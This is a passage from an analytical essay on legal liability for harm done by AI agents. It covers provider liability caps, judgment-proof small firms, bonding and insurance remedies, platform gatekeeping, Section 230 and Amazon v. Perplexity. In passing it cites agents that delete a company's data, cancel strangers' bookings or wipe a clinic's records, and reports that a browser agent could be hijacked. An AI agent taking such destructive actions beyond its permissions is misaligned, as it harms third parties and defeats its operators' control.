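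PocketOS could claim very little under Anysphere's current terms. The wording may have differed in April, but Anysphere had already told users in an update that they bear all the risks of using its suggestions. *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) dates that update to June 2025. If PocketOS had let the agent run commands without approval, it had also assumed the risk of data loss. For customers who sign up online, Anysphere also excludes liability for lost profits and other indirect losses. For businesses, it excludes liability for lost data, revenue and profits even when the loss is direct, and makes the customer responsible for keeping backups.

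Suppose that forty rental firms each lost $5,000 and that PocketOS paid Anysphere $200 a month. (Both dollar figures are invented.) Of the $200,000 total loss, Anysphere's liability would be capped at $1,200 (0.6%) under the online terms or $2,400 (1.2%) under the business agreement. For the business cap to match the loss, PocketOS would have to spend nearly $17,000 a month on Cursor. To recover anything, PocketOS would first have to prove a claim that the other clauses don't exclude.

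PocketOS eventually got its data back, which greatly reduced the harm. Much of the remaining harm was probably disruption and lost business, which these contracts exclude.

The rental firms had contracts with PocketOS, and presumably none with Anysphere. If PocketOS had similarly capped its own liability, each rental firm could recover a few months' subscription from PocketOS, which could recover a few months' fees from Anysphere. When every contract in a chain has a cap tied to fees, most of the loss stays with whoever suffered it. If PocketOS had no such cap, it might owe its customers the full $200,000 and be able to pass on almost none of it.

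If Cursor supplied Claude as part of its service, Anthropic's customer was Anysphere, not PocketOS. PocketOS would not have accepted Anthropic's liability cap, but it would also have had no contract to sue on. It would have to bring a negligence claim and would face the same obstacles as the clinic.

Cloud companies have begun to cover agents in their contracts too. Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, announced in its *Updates to legal terms* that it had rewritten its terms to clarify "shared responsibility" when AI, including another company's AI, acts on a customer's account.

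### What the contracts cannot change

A contract generally binds only the people who accept it. The clinic never agreed to OpenAI's cap, so if it proved negligence, it could claim its full $100,000. But OpenAI's business agreement also gives no rights to outsiders, so the clinic couldn't sue the concierge business for breaking a promise to OpenAI to supervise the agent.

Regulators aren't bound either, so California can sue OpenAI without having accepted its arbitration clause.

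Some laws also override the terms between a provider and its customers. OpenAI limits its liability only as far as the law allows, and has separate terms for individuals in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. EU and UK law generally prevents companies from excluding liability to consumers for death or personal injury, and EU rules can void a term that creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense, according to a summary by ConductAtlas. Companies can't use a contract to limit their liability to injured people under the EU's new Product Liability Directive. California law, which governs OpenAI's and Anthropic's American contracts, doesn't let a company exempt itself from liability for its own fraud or wilful injury.

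Most of this protection is for consumers, and someone who buys an agent for their business usually doesn't count as one. A sole trader is then in the same legal category as a bank, despite not having a bank's legal staff. Australia is an exception because its ban on unfair terms in standard contracts also protects most small businesses.

### Providers as private rule-makers

Providers also use their contracts to regulate what customers do, through usage policies that they can enforce without going to court. OpenAI warns that anyone who breaks its usage policies "may lose access to our systems". It can suspend an individual's account if it decides that their use could harm OpenAI, its users "or anyone else". That last phrase covers the clinic, which has no contract with OpenAI.

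These private rules have no exemption for small firms, unlike American job-discrimination law. OpenAI's terms for individuals forbid even a sole owner from using output about a person to make decisions about employment, housing, credit or insurance. Anthropic can ask business customers for information to verify their identity and how they use the service, which could help identify who is behind an agent.

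Anthropic's business customers must also make sure that their own users follow its usage policy, and must warn them not to rely on factual claims without checking them. A firm that builds on OpenAI's API is responsible for what its users do with the product. A provider can therefore set rules for people it has never dealt with, and can cut off the firm that serves them if they break those rules. A later section covers how well providers can detect such violations.

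Suspension works much faster than a lawsuit. If an agent were deleting a clinic's records, OpenAI could in principle stop it the same day. But these clauses allow providers to suspend customers without requiring them to. OpenAI "may" suspend a customer, and the clinic can't make it do so. Suspension also doesn't compensate anyone for the harm already done.

Customers have few safeguards against a mistaken suspension. Anysphere can cut off people who signed up online at any time without notice, and it accepts no liability for the consequences. They can appeal only by emailing the company. Business customers get somewhat better treatment. Anthropic must give them 30 days' notice to end the contract without cause, but it can suspend them immediately if it reasonably believes they have broken its rules. It will try to give written notice and to restore access once the problem is fixed. It won't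 compensate them for profits lost in the meantime, and that loss could put a firm out of business if Claude agents do all its work.

Providers may also use this power for commercial reasons. According to the website AI Hackers, which isn't a strong source, Anthropic cut off most of the direct access that Windsurf, a rival coding tool, had to some Claude models in June 2025, with less than a week's notice. In January 2026, it blocked some other third-party tools. AI Hackers interprets both moves as protecting Anthropic's business. A small firm whose service relied on one of those tools could have lost that service without breaking any rule.

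### Who can negotiate

A company with enough purchasing power could negotiate a higher cap or a broader indemnity, because at both OpenAI and Anysphere an order form takes precedence over the standard agreement. These deals are mostly private, so it's hard to know how often providers agree to such terms.

Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, an ordering page that OpenAI writes for its website also counts as an order form. Most changes to OpenAI's terms don't affect an order form that both sides have signed, but a customer who ordered through the automated page has to accept the new terms or leave.

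Even when the same formula sets every customer's cap, larger customers can recover more. Anthropic's liability is capped at $5 million for a company that spends $5 million a year with it, but at $2,400 for a firm that spends $2,400. This is unfair to small customers whose potential losses are large relative to their spending, such as a two-person firm with a cheap subscription that can hold the records of forty businesses. For shops that list their products through OpenAI, the company's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* cap its liability at a flat $1,000.

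The rules on disputes make small claims even harder to pursue. A sole trader in Ohio who wanted $1,200 from Anysphere would have to sue in one of two Texas counties, and could combine the case with other customers' cases only if Anysphere agreed. A large company with a $5 million dispute could afford to litigate almost anywhere. OpenAI's arbitration rules are less restrictive because they let individuals use a small-claims court. When at least 25 people with the same or similar lawyers bring similar claims, the arbitrators handle them in batches of up to 50.

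## What happens when the responsible firm cannot pay

Suppose a court orders the concierge business to pay the clinic $100,000. If the business has $8,000 in the bank and two laptops, the clinic will recover perhaps a tenth of its loss. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the damages a court might award. Owners with little to lose also have less reason to prevent harm in the first place.

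### Why a poor firm takes less care

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the standard economic account of this effect. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, puts the core of it in one expression. A firm that is liable for any harm it causes chooses its level of care to minimise

$$x + p(x)\,\min(h, y)$$

where $x$ is the cost of care, $p(x)$ is the chance of an accident given that care, $h$ is the harm an accident would do and $y$ is the firm's assets. Society would want the firm to minimise $x + p(x)h$. The two differ whenever $y$ is smaller than $h$, because the firm can't lose more than it has.

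Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of doing $1 million of damage in a year, and spending $10,000 on testing and approval steps would cut that chance to 1%. For a firm that could pay the full $1 million, the precaution would cut expected damages from $50,000 to $10,000. That saves $40,000, so the firm takes the precaution. A firm with $100,000 can lose at most that amount, so the precaution would cut its expected damages from $5,000 to $1,000. That saves only $4,000, so the firm does better by skipping the precaution and risking bankruptcy. A firm needs assets of more than $250,000 before the precaution saves it more than $10,000.

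Poor firms may also take on work that nobody should be doing. Work worth $15,000 a year to the firm, for example, would have a total cost of $20,000 even if done carefully ($10,000 of care and $10,000 of expected harm). But the firm with $100,000 expects to pay only $5,000 in damages if it takes no care, so it goes ahead.

Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence law, where a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. In the example, the firm would weigh $10,000 of care against a 5% chance of losing everything, so it would take care if it had more than $200,000. Most two-person businesses have less than that and would still find it cheaper not to take care.

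Cheaper precautions would help more. If agents could do the testing for $3,000, the firm with $100,000 would find it worthwhile, because testing saves the firm $4,000. Agents that lower the cost of compliance could therefore offset some of the damage done by having so many small firms.

The model assumes that owners act only on calculated self-interest, and many don't. An owner may also lose future income and a good reputation, neither of which is included in $y$ if it counts only what a court could seize today. A travel agent with thirty years of loyal customers has a lot to lose even with an empty bank account, while someone who can set up a new business with the same AI agents next week has much less.

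### Limited liability and the owner's own money

Owners can also make a firm poor on purpose. A company is legally separate from its shareholders, who normally lose only what they invested. A concierge owner could keep the brand and the savings in one company and run the agents through another that has only $5,000 and a software subscription. If an agent does $1 million of damage, the second company goes bankrupt and the first keeps operating. Even a very profitable company can be kept poor if it pays out its profits to its owners every year. Creditors can sometimes recover payments that a company made when it was already insolvent or was trying to cheat them, but ordinary dividends from a healthy business are usually safe.

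American courts can "pierce the corporate veil" and make the owner pay the company's debts. They generally look for an owner who treated the company's money as their own, gave it far too little money for its risks or used it to commit fraud. It isn't enough that the owner is the only shareholder or that the company can't pay.

Limited liability protects a company's owners from its debts, but not from liability for their own wrongs. That exception probably matters more for one-person firms, because the owner is usually the only person who could have been careless, whereas shareholders in a large firm rarely commit the careless act themselves. If the concierge owner switched off the approval step, the clinic could sue both the owner and the company for negligence. Many people who run a business alone never form a company, so all their property is at risk except what bankruptcy law protects.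 A small firm's owner may therefore be more exposed than a large firm's owners, but still have far too little to pay for a serious accident.

The US Supreme Court drew a similar line for polluters in *United States v. Bestfoods* in 1998. The case concerned Superfund, the federal law that makes those responsible for toxic sites pay to clean them up. Appeals courts had disagreed about when a parent company must pay for a subsidiary that can't. Some had held parents directly liable because of their general involvement in the subsidiary's business (Hopkins, 1999). The Supreme Court decided that a parent is liable as an operator only if it helped run the polluting facility itself.

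### Evidence from hazardous industries

*Bestfoods* let researchers test Shavell's prediction because it strengthened parent companies' protection from liability in some parts of the country and changed little in others. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used data on 6,953 parent companies to compare plants in both groups of regions before and after the decision. They also compared plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals, so a slump in one chemical's market shouldn't distort the result.

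In the five years after the decision, toxic ground pollution rose by about 5% to 9% at the affected plants relative to the others. The affected plants also made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes that would have reduced pollution. Akey and Appel found no change in output or employment, which suggests that pollution rose because the plants took less care, not because they produced more. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries that were already less able to pay, as the model predicts.

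An increase of 5% to 9% isn't huge, but these subsidiaries belonged to groups that often had other reasons to be careful, such as regulators and a reputation. Superfund cleanups were also expensive, costing $43 million on average. When the government claimed billions from companies such as Lyondell Chemical, the companies filed for bankruptcy and the government recovered only a fraction.

A study of chemical companies supports the same conclusion, but its evidence is weaker. Each extra layer in a corporate group was associated with 39% more toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries*. Companies with dirtier operations may have more reason to add layers, so the layers may not have caused the pollution.

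In 1990, Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins studied whether liability changes the number of small firms. They reasoned that a large company facing claims for slow-developing illnesses, such as cancers caused by workplace chemicals, could leave the dangerous stage of production to a small supplier that might no longer exist when workers fell ill. Comparing industries with different levels of hazard, they estimated that the incentive to avoid liability increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. This is the most worrying of these results for AI agents because it suggests that liability itself can scatter risky work. But hazardous industries may have gained small firms for other reasons, which a comparison across industries can't rule out.

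The best evidence on a remedy comes from Texas. A 2001 law required every oil and gas producer to have a bond or similar backing, so that an insurer or bank would cover damage the producer couldn't pay for. Many of the producers were as small as the businesses in this debate, and three fifths of all producers had revenue below about $251,000 a year. The rule took effect for each firm at its next annual licence renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so firms couldn't choose when the rule applied to them.

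Boomhower, in the *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, reports what happened next.

| Outcome | Change in Texas |
|---|---|
| Smallest fifth of firms leaving the industry | 28.3% in the year the rule arrived, up from 16.5% the year before |
| Largest fifth of firms leaving | 7.1%, up from 7.0% |
| Output of the smallest four fifths | Down about 5% |
| Wells abandoned by departing firms, per lease | Down 65% |
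| Violations of water-protection rules, per lease | Down 25% |
| Well blowouts, per active drilling rig | Down 69% |

National trends don't seem to explain the results. When Boomhower used producers in neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison group, the effect on departures was slightly larger, and the fall in blowouts was smaller but still 51%. The blowout figures cover the whole state because the records were hard to match to individual firms, so they can't show that small firms caused the improvement. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) provides that evidence from violations, which fell noticeably among small drillers and hardly changed among large ones. The small firms with the worst records left the industry.

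Most of the work continued under other owners. Among the most productive sites held by the smallest three fifths of firms, 12.8% changed hands that year, compared with 3.9% in the years before and after. The bond requirement therefore cleaned up the industry and also concentrated it somewhat. The firms that left presumably included some careful ones that couldn't afford the bond, but the figures don't show how many.

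The reverse can happen when there is too little financial backing. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) followed hundreds of thousands of wells that changed hands between 1992 and 2023. Low-value wells were especially likely to go to low-value firms, and wells that had changed hands were less likely to be plugged at the end of their lives. Something similar could happen if a large travel company, worried about its AI agents, handed the riskiest tasks to two-person contractors.

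### What each remedy costs an honest firm

Shavell compares several ways to restore the incentive to take care. The table shows the cost of four of them, and of bonds, for a careful firm with $100,000 in assets and the same 1% chance of doing $1 million of damage. These costs are in addition to the $10,000 the firm already spends on care.

| Remedy | Extra cost to the careful firm | What a victim could collect |
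|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | $10,000 a year if the insurer can verify the care, and up to $50,000 if it can't, before the insurer's own costs | $1 million |
| A $1 million bond | About $20,000 a year at a 2% fee, and perhaps cash as security | $1 million |
| Minimum assets of $250,000 | Another $150,000 in capital, or the firm must close | $250,000 |
| Liability for a solvent partner | Higher prices, by about $10,000 a year if the partner passes on the risk | $1 million |
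| Safety rules applied in advance | Time spent on paperwork and inspections | $100,000 |

Insurance has to be compulsory because poor firms have little reason to buy it. A fair premium for the careless version of this firm would be $50,000, and $45,000 of that would pay for harm beyond its assets, which the firm would not have to cover if it were uninsured. With compulsory insurance, the firm's incentive to be careful depends on whether the insurer can see how careful it is. If the insurer can, spending $10,000 on care saves the firm $40,000 in premiums, so it has the same incentive as a rich firm. If the insurer can't, the premium is the same either way, and the firm may take even less care than it would have without insurance. Shavell adds that paying the premium leaves the firm with less of its own money to lose.

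A freelance bookkeeper with $60,000 in sales could hardly afford a $10,000 premium. But if that premium reflects the risk accurately, the bookkeeper's agent already imposes that cost on other people. A premium wrongly excludes a firm only if it overstates the risk, or if the business is worthwhile but can't raise the money to pay it.

With a bond, the surety (the company that issues it) pays the victim if the firm doesn't, then tries to get its money back from the firm. Oil & Gas Journal's *Raising supplemental bonding ups small company liabilities* gives the example of a $1 million bond that costs $20,000 a year, of which about $6,666 goes toward covering losses. At that rate, covering a single $1 million loss would take 150 annual payments, so the surety has to choose firms it expects almost never to fail. A bond is therefore more like a line of credit, which new firms with few assets find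 hard to get.

Small oil producers complained about this when the federal government raised its minimum bonds in 2024. The bond for a single lease went from $10,000 to $150,000, and the statewide bond from $25,000 to $500,000. In Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Fights Biden Rule Some Say Tries To Price Out Oil* (2025), a small producer said that tying up cash in bonds would leave less money for plugging old wells. The producer had an interest in saying so, but the argument is the same as Shavell's about premiums.

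The old federal minimums show the opposite risk, that bonds are set too low. Bonds on federal land averaged $2,122 per well in 2019, while cleanup cost between $20,000 and $145,000, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Reform Federal Oil and Gas Bonding*. Cleanup costs can also rise after a bond is set. Despite its successful reform, Texas faced a record bill of $202 million for abandoned wells by May 2026. Cowan (2026), in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars*, attributes this to more wells, deeper wells and higher costs. A bond fixed in dollars would probably go out of date even faster for AI agents, because the damage they can do changes with each new model.

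A minimum asset requirement, the bluntest remedy, keeps out the firms with the least to lose, but also careful firms that could easily pay for the harm they are likely to cause. In an example from Shavell (1986), a chemical plant might do several million dollars of damage, but its expected loss is only about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude some owners who would willingly have paid the $100,000. For this reason, Shavell finds that the best minimum is always below the full harm. But unlike insurance, a minimum doesn't weaken the incentives of the firms that remain.

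Shavell argues that making a solvent partner liable works to the extent that the partner can control what the firm does. A model provider charging $200 a month would have to raise its price about fivefold to cover $10,000 of expected harm from a customer. It might prefer to refuse such customers or limit what their agents can do. Joint and several liability already has some of this effect when the provider is partly at fault.

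Safety rules don't depend on the firm's wealth, provided somebody enforces them before an accident. But they don't discourage work that isn't worth its risks. Suppose a firm's work is worth $15,000, following the rules costs $10,000, and the expected harm is still $10,000. If the firm expects to pay only $1,000 in damages, it will go ahead, although the total cost to everyone is $20,000. Regulators also have to know which precautions work, which is hard with a technology this new.

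This applies mainly to victims who are strangers to the firm, such as the clinic. Where the victims are the firm's own customers, Shavell thinks that compulsory insurance and minimum asset requirements tend to do more harm than good, because customers can consider the risk when they decide what to buy. His argument assumes that customers know the risk, but the car-rental firms that relied on PocketOS probably didn't know what its coding agent could delete.

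Compensation could also come from outside the firm. The clinic could insure itself, and some American states already have funds for people injured by uninsured drivers. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) considers no-fault schemes for harm caused by AI agents, which would pay victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. If small firms paid a flat levy into such a fund, the cost to each could be low, but careful firms would subsidise careless ones and no firm would have a new reason to improve.

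### Insurance for AI agents

So far, some insurers have excluded AI from ordinary policies, while others have begun selling cover for it. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced three exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They apply to general liability insurance, the basic policy that pays when a business injures someone or damages their property.

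| Form | What it removes, where generative AI caused the harm |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Injury and damage under separate policies for products and completed work |

Insurers can choose whether to use the forms, so two firms with the same agent may have different cover. An agent built on a language model would presumably count as generative AI. If such an agent at a two-person firm gave advice that made someone ill, the broadest exclusion could leave the victim to seek compensation from the owner alone, even though the owner had paid for insurance every year.

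The exclusions matter less for the clinic than they might seem to, because a deleted appointment list was probably never covered. Standard general liability policies don't treat electronic data as tangible property. To insure against that loss, the concierge business would need professional liability or cyber insurance, which Verisk's three forms don't change. Some insurers have also drafted exclusions for professional policies, including an "absolute" one from W. R. Berkley that applies to almost any use of AI. In late 2025, Berkley, AIG and Great American were among the insurers asking American regulators to approve AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use its own at that point. Insurers don't have to use an exclusion once it is approved, so these filings are a poor guide to how many firms have lost cover.

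Insurers fear flaws that every customer's agent shares. They can usually pay for one careless bookkeeper's mistakes out of the premiums of many careful bookkeepers, but this doesn't work if all of them rent the same agent and it fails for everyone at once.

Other companies have started to insure AI directly. Munich Re has covered the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began selling policies, backed by Lloyd's of London insurers, that pay when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a San Francisco startup, combines insurance for agents with a safety standard and audits against it.

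These policies come close to the favourable case in Shavell's model, in which the insurer can see how careful the firm is. Agents may be easier to check than employees, since an insurer can test an agent on a thousand errands and read its permissions. But a two-person firm can change its agent far more quickly than a factory can change its machinery. The owner might pass an audit in January and switch off the approval step in February. The insurer could demand continuous access to the logs, or refuse to pay claims when the approval step was off. A refusal would punish the owner but leave the clinic with a judgment against a business that has $8,000.

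## When the law makes intermediaries and platforms answer for others

If the concierge business can't pay the clinic and its insurer won't, the law may hold an intermediary responsible. An intermediary is a company that others must go through to act, such as a bank, an online marketplace or the booking platform that stores the clinic's appointment list. Intermediaries are usually easier to find than their customers and have more money, but they didn't commit the wrong and may not have known about it.

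### Gatekeepers and least-cost avoiders

*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) gives the standard account of when it makes sense to hold private parties liable for misconduct they could disrupt by withholding their cooperation. A dishonest company that wants to sell shares, for example, needs an accountant to approve its books. An accountant who refuses can stop the fraud before anyone loses money.

Kraakman set four conditions for holding a gatekeeper liable. Ordinary penalties must be failing to deter serious wrongdoing, and the gatekeeper must lack enough reason of its own to step in. The gatekeeper must also be able to stop the wrong reliably, even if the wrongdoer has alternatives, and legal rules must be able to make it detect wrongs at a reasonable cost. Cheap agents probably make ordinary penalties fail more often, because more deployers will be judgment-proof. Whether a particular intermediary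 would make a good gatekeeper depends on four practical questions.

| Question | The gym's booking platform | Amazon, when an outside seller lists unsafe batteries |
|---|---|---|
| Can it detect the wrong? | Easily, because one customer's login is cancelling another's booking | Partly, from complaints, returns and safety certificates |
| Can it stop the wrong? | Yes, with an authorisation check | Yes, by removing the listing and holding any stock in its warehouses |
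| Can wrongdoers go around it? | Hardly, if the gym takes bookings nowhere else | Yes, by opening a new account or moving to another marketplace |
| How much lawful activity would it block? | Almost none | Possibly a lot, if it drops small sellers that it can't vet |

The booking platform does unusually well because it only has to reject one kind of command. Kraakman called this kind of gatekeeper a "bouncer", as opposed to a "chaperone", which keeps watch throughout a longer relationship. Many harmful agent actions look like ordinary use until somebody complains. A platform could stop these only by acting as a chaperone, which costs more and involves watching a great deal of lawful activity.

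Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) argues that the law should generally put the cost of an accident on the least-cost avoider, the party who could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose agents that cancel strangers' gym bookings do $5,000 of harm a year. The software company could prevent this with a $1,000 check, while a hundred members would each have to spend $200 worth of time approving their agents' actions, or $20,000 in total. The company is the least-cost avoider, and it would add the check if it were liable. If everyone involved could bargain easily, the members might pay the company to add it, but the victims don't know in advance whose agent will harm them.

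In 2004 Doug Lichtman and Eric Posner made a similar case in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*. People who release computer viruses are hard to trace and can rarely pay for the harm, whereas an internet provider can often spot an infected computer and disconnect it. Lichtman and Posner wanted providers to bear some liability for attacks from their subscribers. They recognised that providers might drop marginal subscribers and that users might stop protecting themselves, but didn't think these risks justified complete immunity. Their argument carries over quite well to agents, since the owner of an infected computer, like Andrew, often doesn't know what the software is doing.

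### Section 230 and an agent's words

American law mostly does not make online services answer for their users' speech. In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards, so a service that ignored its users' posts would have been safer. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider" and protects services that remove material in good faith. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) says this lets internet companies act as carriers, like a phone company, or as publishers, like a newspaper, whichever suits them.

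Whether Section 230 covers an agent's words depends largely on whether "another" party provided them. A company that is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing a statement counts as its content provider and loses the protection. Suppose an agent on the concierge business's website falsely tells visitors that the clinic has lost its licence. If no source contained that claim, it is hard to name anyone else who provided it. Schneier makes this argument about Google's AI summaries, which rewrite other people's words much as a newspaper article does. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have also said it doesn't protect generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same at a 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, but the Supreme Court decided that case without interpreting Section 230.

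The main argument for protection is that a model draws on other people's text and responds to a user's instructions. American courts have protected search engines that automatically extract snippets from web pages, and an agent that accurately repeats a false claim from a website does something similar. Another argument is that small developers couldn't survive a lawsuit over every false sentence. The comparison with search seems reasonable for quotations but weak for claims the model invented, which were the problem in the Munich case against Google.

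Section 230 should matter less when an agent does something other than publish. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let Santa Monica bar home-rental platforms from processing bookings for unlicensed homes. The court reasoned that the rule governed transactions and did not require the platforms to monitor what hosts posted. A claim about an agent that deleted an appointment list would also have little to do with publishing.

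Schneier proposes treating AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal took roughly this view when Air Canada tried to avoid honouring a discount its chatbot had promised. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". Like the employer analogy, Schneier's proposal helps victims only when the deployer can pay.

### Amazon and its missing sellers

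Courts have gone further in holding platforms responsible for dangerous goods, though they disagree. More than half of the items sold on Amazon come from outside sellers, many of them small and some abroad. When a product injures someone and its seller can't be found, the victim usually sues Amazon.

| Case | What happened | Result for Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| *Oberdorf* (federal court, Pennsylvania law, 2019) | A dog collar broke and the leash recoiled, blinding the buyer in one eye | A panel ruled that Amazon was a seller, but the full court set the ruling aside, and the parties settled in 2020 |
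| *Bolger* (California, 2020) | A replacement laptop battery exploded and burned the buyer | Strict liability can apply; the state's supreme court declined to review the case |
| *Loomis* (California, 2021) | A hoverboard caught fire | Strict liability can apply even though the seller shipped the product itself |
| *McMillan* (Texas, 2021) | A toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control | Not liable as a seller, because it never owned the product |

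In *Bolger*, Amazon had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped the order in its own packaging. The seller, a Hong Kong company trading under another name, never appeared in court. The judges reasoned that Amazon was well placed to pressure its suppliers and might be the only company in the chain the buyer could reach. Section 230 didn't protect Amazon, because the claim concerned its part in the sale. A buyer with the same injury in Texas would probably get nothing from Amazon, even if Amazon had handled the sale the same way.

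The Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal regulator, sided with California under a different law. In July 2024 it ruled that Amazon is a "distributor" of goods that outside sellers keep in its warehouses. The case covered more than 400,000 items, including carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound and hairdryers that could electrocute people. In January 2025 the commission ordered Amazon to notify buyers and offer refunds. Amazon sued in March 2025 to overturn the order, arguing that it merely provides logistics for these sellers.

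Since 2021 Amazon has required sellers with more than $10,000 in monthly sales to carry liability insurance. This is close to the compulsory insurance in Shavell's model, except that a private company imposes it. Amazon can do this because sellers want access to its customers. A small software company that runs booking pages for gyms has much less leverage over people whose agents use those pages.

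### Making platforms identify traders

A platform can also help victims without paying them, by making sure they can find the seller. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), an online marketplace must collect a trader's name, address, contact details, identity document and payment account before letting it sell to consumers. The marketplace must make its best efforts to check that the information is reliable, show buyers who the trader is, and suspend traders who don't correct false details. These duties have applied since February 2024.

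In the United States, the INFORM Consumers Act has imposed a narrower version since June 2023. Marketplaces must verify the bank account, tax number and contact details of anyone who makes at least 200 sales totaling $5,000 or more in a year. Sellers with at least $20,000 in annual revenue on the platform must generally also show buyers their name and address.

Identifying sellers costs less than the other remedies and blocks few honest sellers. But it doesn't help a victim recover money from a seller who can't pay, and the DSA's trader rules protect consumers who buy something, so they wouldn't help the person who lost a place at the gym. The rules also exempt most small marketplaces, and because the EU defines "small" partly by headcount, some two-person marketplaces with large sales could be exempt.

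The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives some platforms a stronger reason to know their sellers. If a platform presents a product in a way that would make an ordinary consumer think the platform supplied it, an injured person can ask the platform to name either the supplier or a responsible company in the EU. A platform that can't do so within a month may itself have to pay for the harm.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

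While Amazon was resisting responsibility for its sellers, it also tried to control which agents its customers could use. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. In an October cease-and-desist letter, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity was hiding the agent's identity and so interfering with Amazon's efforts to manage security risks. It also cited reports that attackers could hijack Comet to steal data. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity had declined to use an identifying line of text that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

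Amazon sued in November under the federal hacking law and its California equivalent. In March 2026, a district court barred the Assistant from Amazon accounts. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that, under the court's reasoning, a website's ban on agents could make their access illegal even if the account holder had given permission.

The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August because of how Comet works. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the user's own browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to go next but never contact Amazon's servers. Hacking law punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges concluded that this person was the user,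 because the Assistant is "a tool, not a person". They also worried that Amazon's theory could make criminals of ordinary people who shop with an agent. The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, called the judges' conclusion legally and technically right.

The court ruled narrowly and did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort for the Assistant's actions, as McCarthy (2026) emphasises in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. Ropes & Gray suggest that an agent might be treated differently if it contacts a website directly from its provider's servers. If so, providers can reduce their exposure under hacking law by running their software on customers' computers, so that the customer is the one who "accessed" the website. By that reasoning, it may have been Andrew, rather than the maker of OpenClaw, who accessed the gym's system.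 He probably lacked the necessary intent, so perhaps neither would be liable under hacking law.

In a comment published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the decision leaves users, since Amazon might sue them instead and ordinary people can't be expected to check every website's terms before sending an agent there. Goldman also recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won against RMG, which supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce tickets. Courts may still hold a software provider responsible if it does enough to help its users, though it is unclear how much help that takes.

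On 18 August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to its contracts, which the judges had said it could still enforce against users. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a message that unauthorised agents violate its conditions of use. The next day it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

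Amazon says it objects to Muse because the agent doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. Amazon also has a commercial interest, since agents bypass the personalised pages it designs for shoppers. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) places the dispute within a wider fight over who controls the shopping experience and the customer relationship.

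Amazon has trouble keeping out harmful agents because an agent can look like an ordinary browser, and a complete ban on agents would mostly stop lawful shopping. It has a good case for requiring agents to identify themselves, because that would make harmful purchases easier to trace. But Amazon could also use this information to block agents that compete with its own tools, so agent providers have a reason to hide what a victim or regulator would most need to know.

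### Delegation rights

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose a compromise based on a "delegation right", an account holder's right to let an automated agent do what the account holder may already do by hand. The account holder remains the customer and can withdraw permission at any time. The agent gains no powers that the account holder lacks, so the right would not cover cancelling a stranger's gym booking, even if the software allowed it.

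Their economic model compares three arrangements. Under platform control, the platform can refuse any agent. Under user control, it must accept any agent that the account holder authorises. Under "certified delegation", it must accept agents that meet published standards but can refuse the rest.

In an invented example of the trade-off, an agent adapted to one platform would create $90,000 of value, and adapting it would cost the agent provider $35,000. Zhang and Xu assume that the user, agent provider and platform divide the value by Shapley bargaining, which gives each party the average of what it would add across every order in which the three could join. If the platform has a veto, no value is created unless all three take part, so each gets $30,000. The provider would lose $5,000, so it doesn't build the agent.

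If users have a protected right to delegate, the user and agent provider might create $60,000 of value even without the platform's cooperation. Their shares rise to $40,000 each, and the platform's falls to $10,000. The provider now makes $5,000, so it builds the agent. Suppose the provider could prevent $10,000 of harm to strangers by spending $3,000 on safety. It has little reason to, since other people bear the harm. If certification requires the spending, the provider still makes $2,000 and the harm is prevented.

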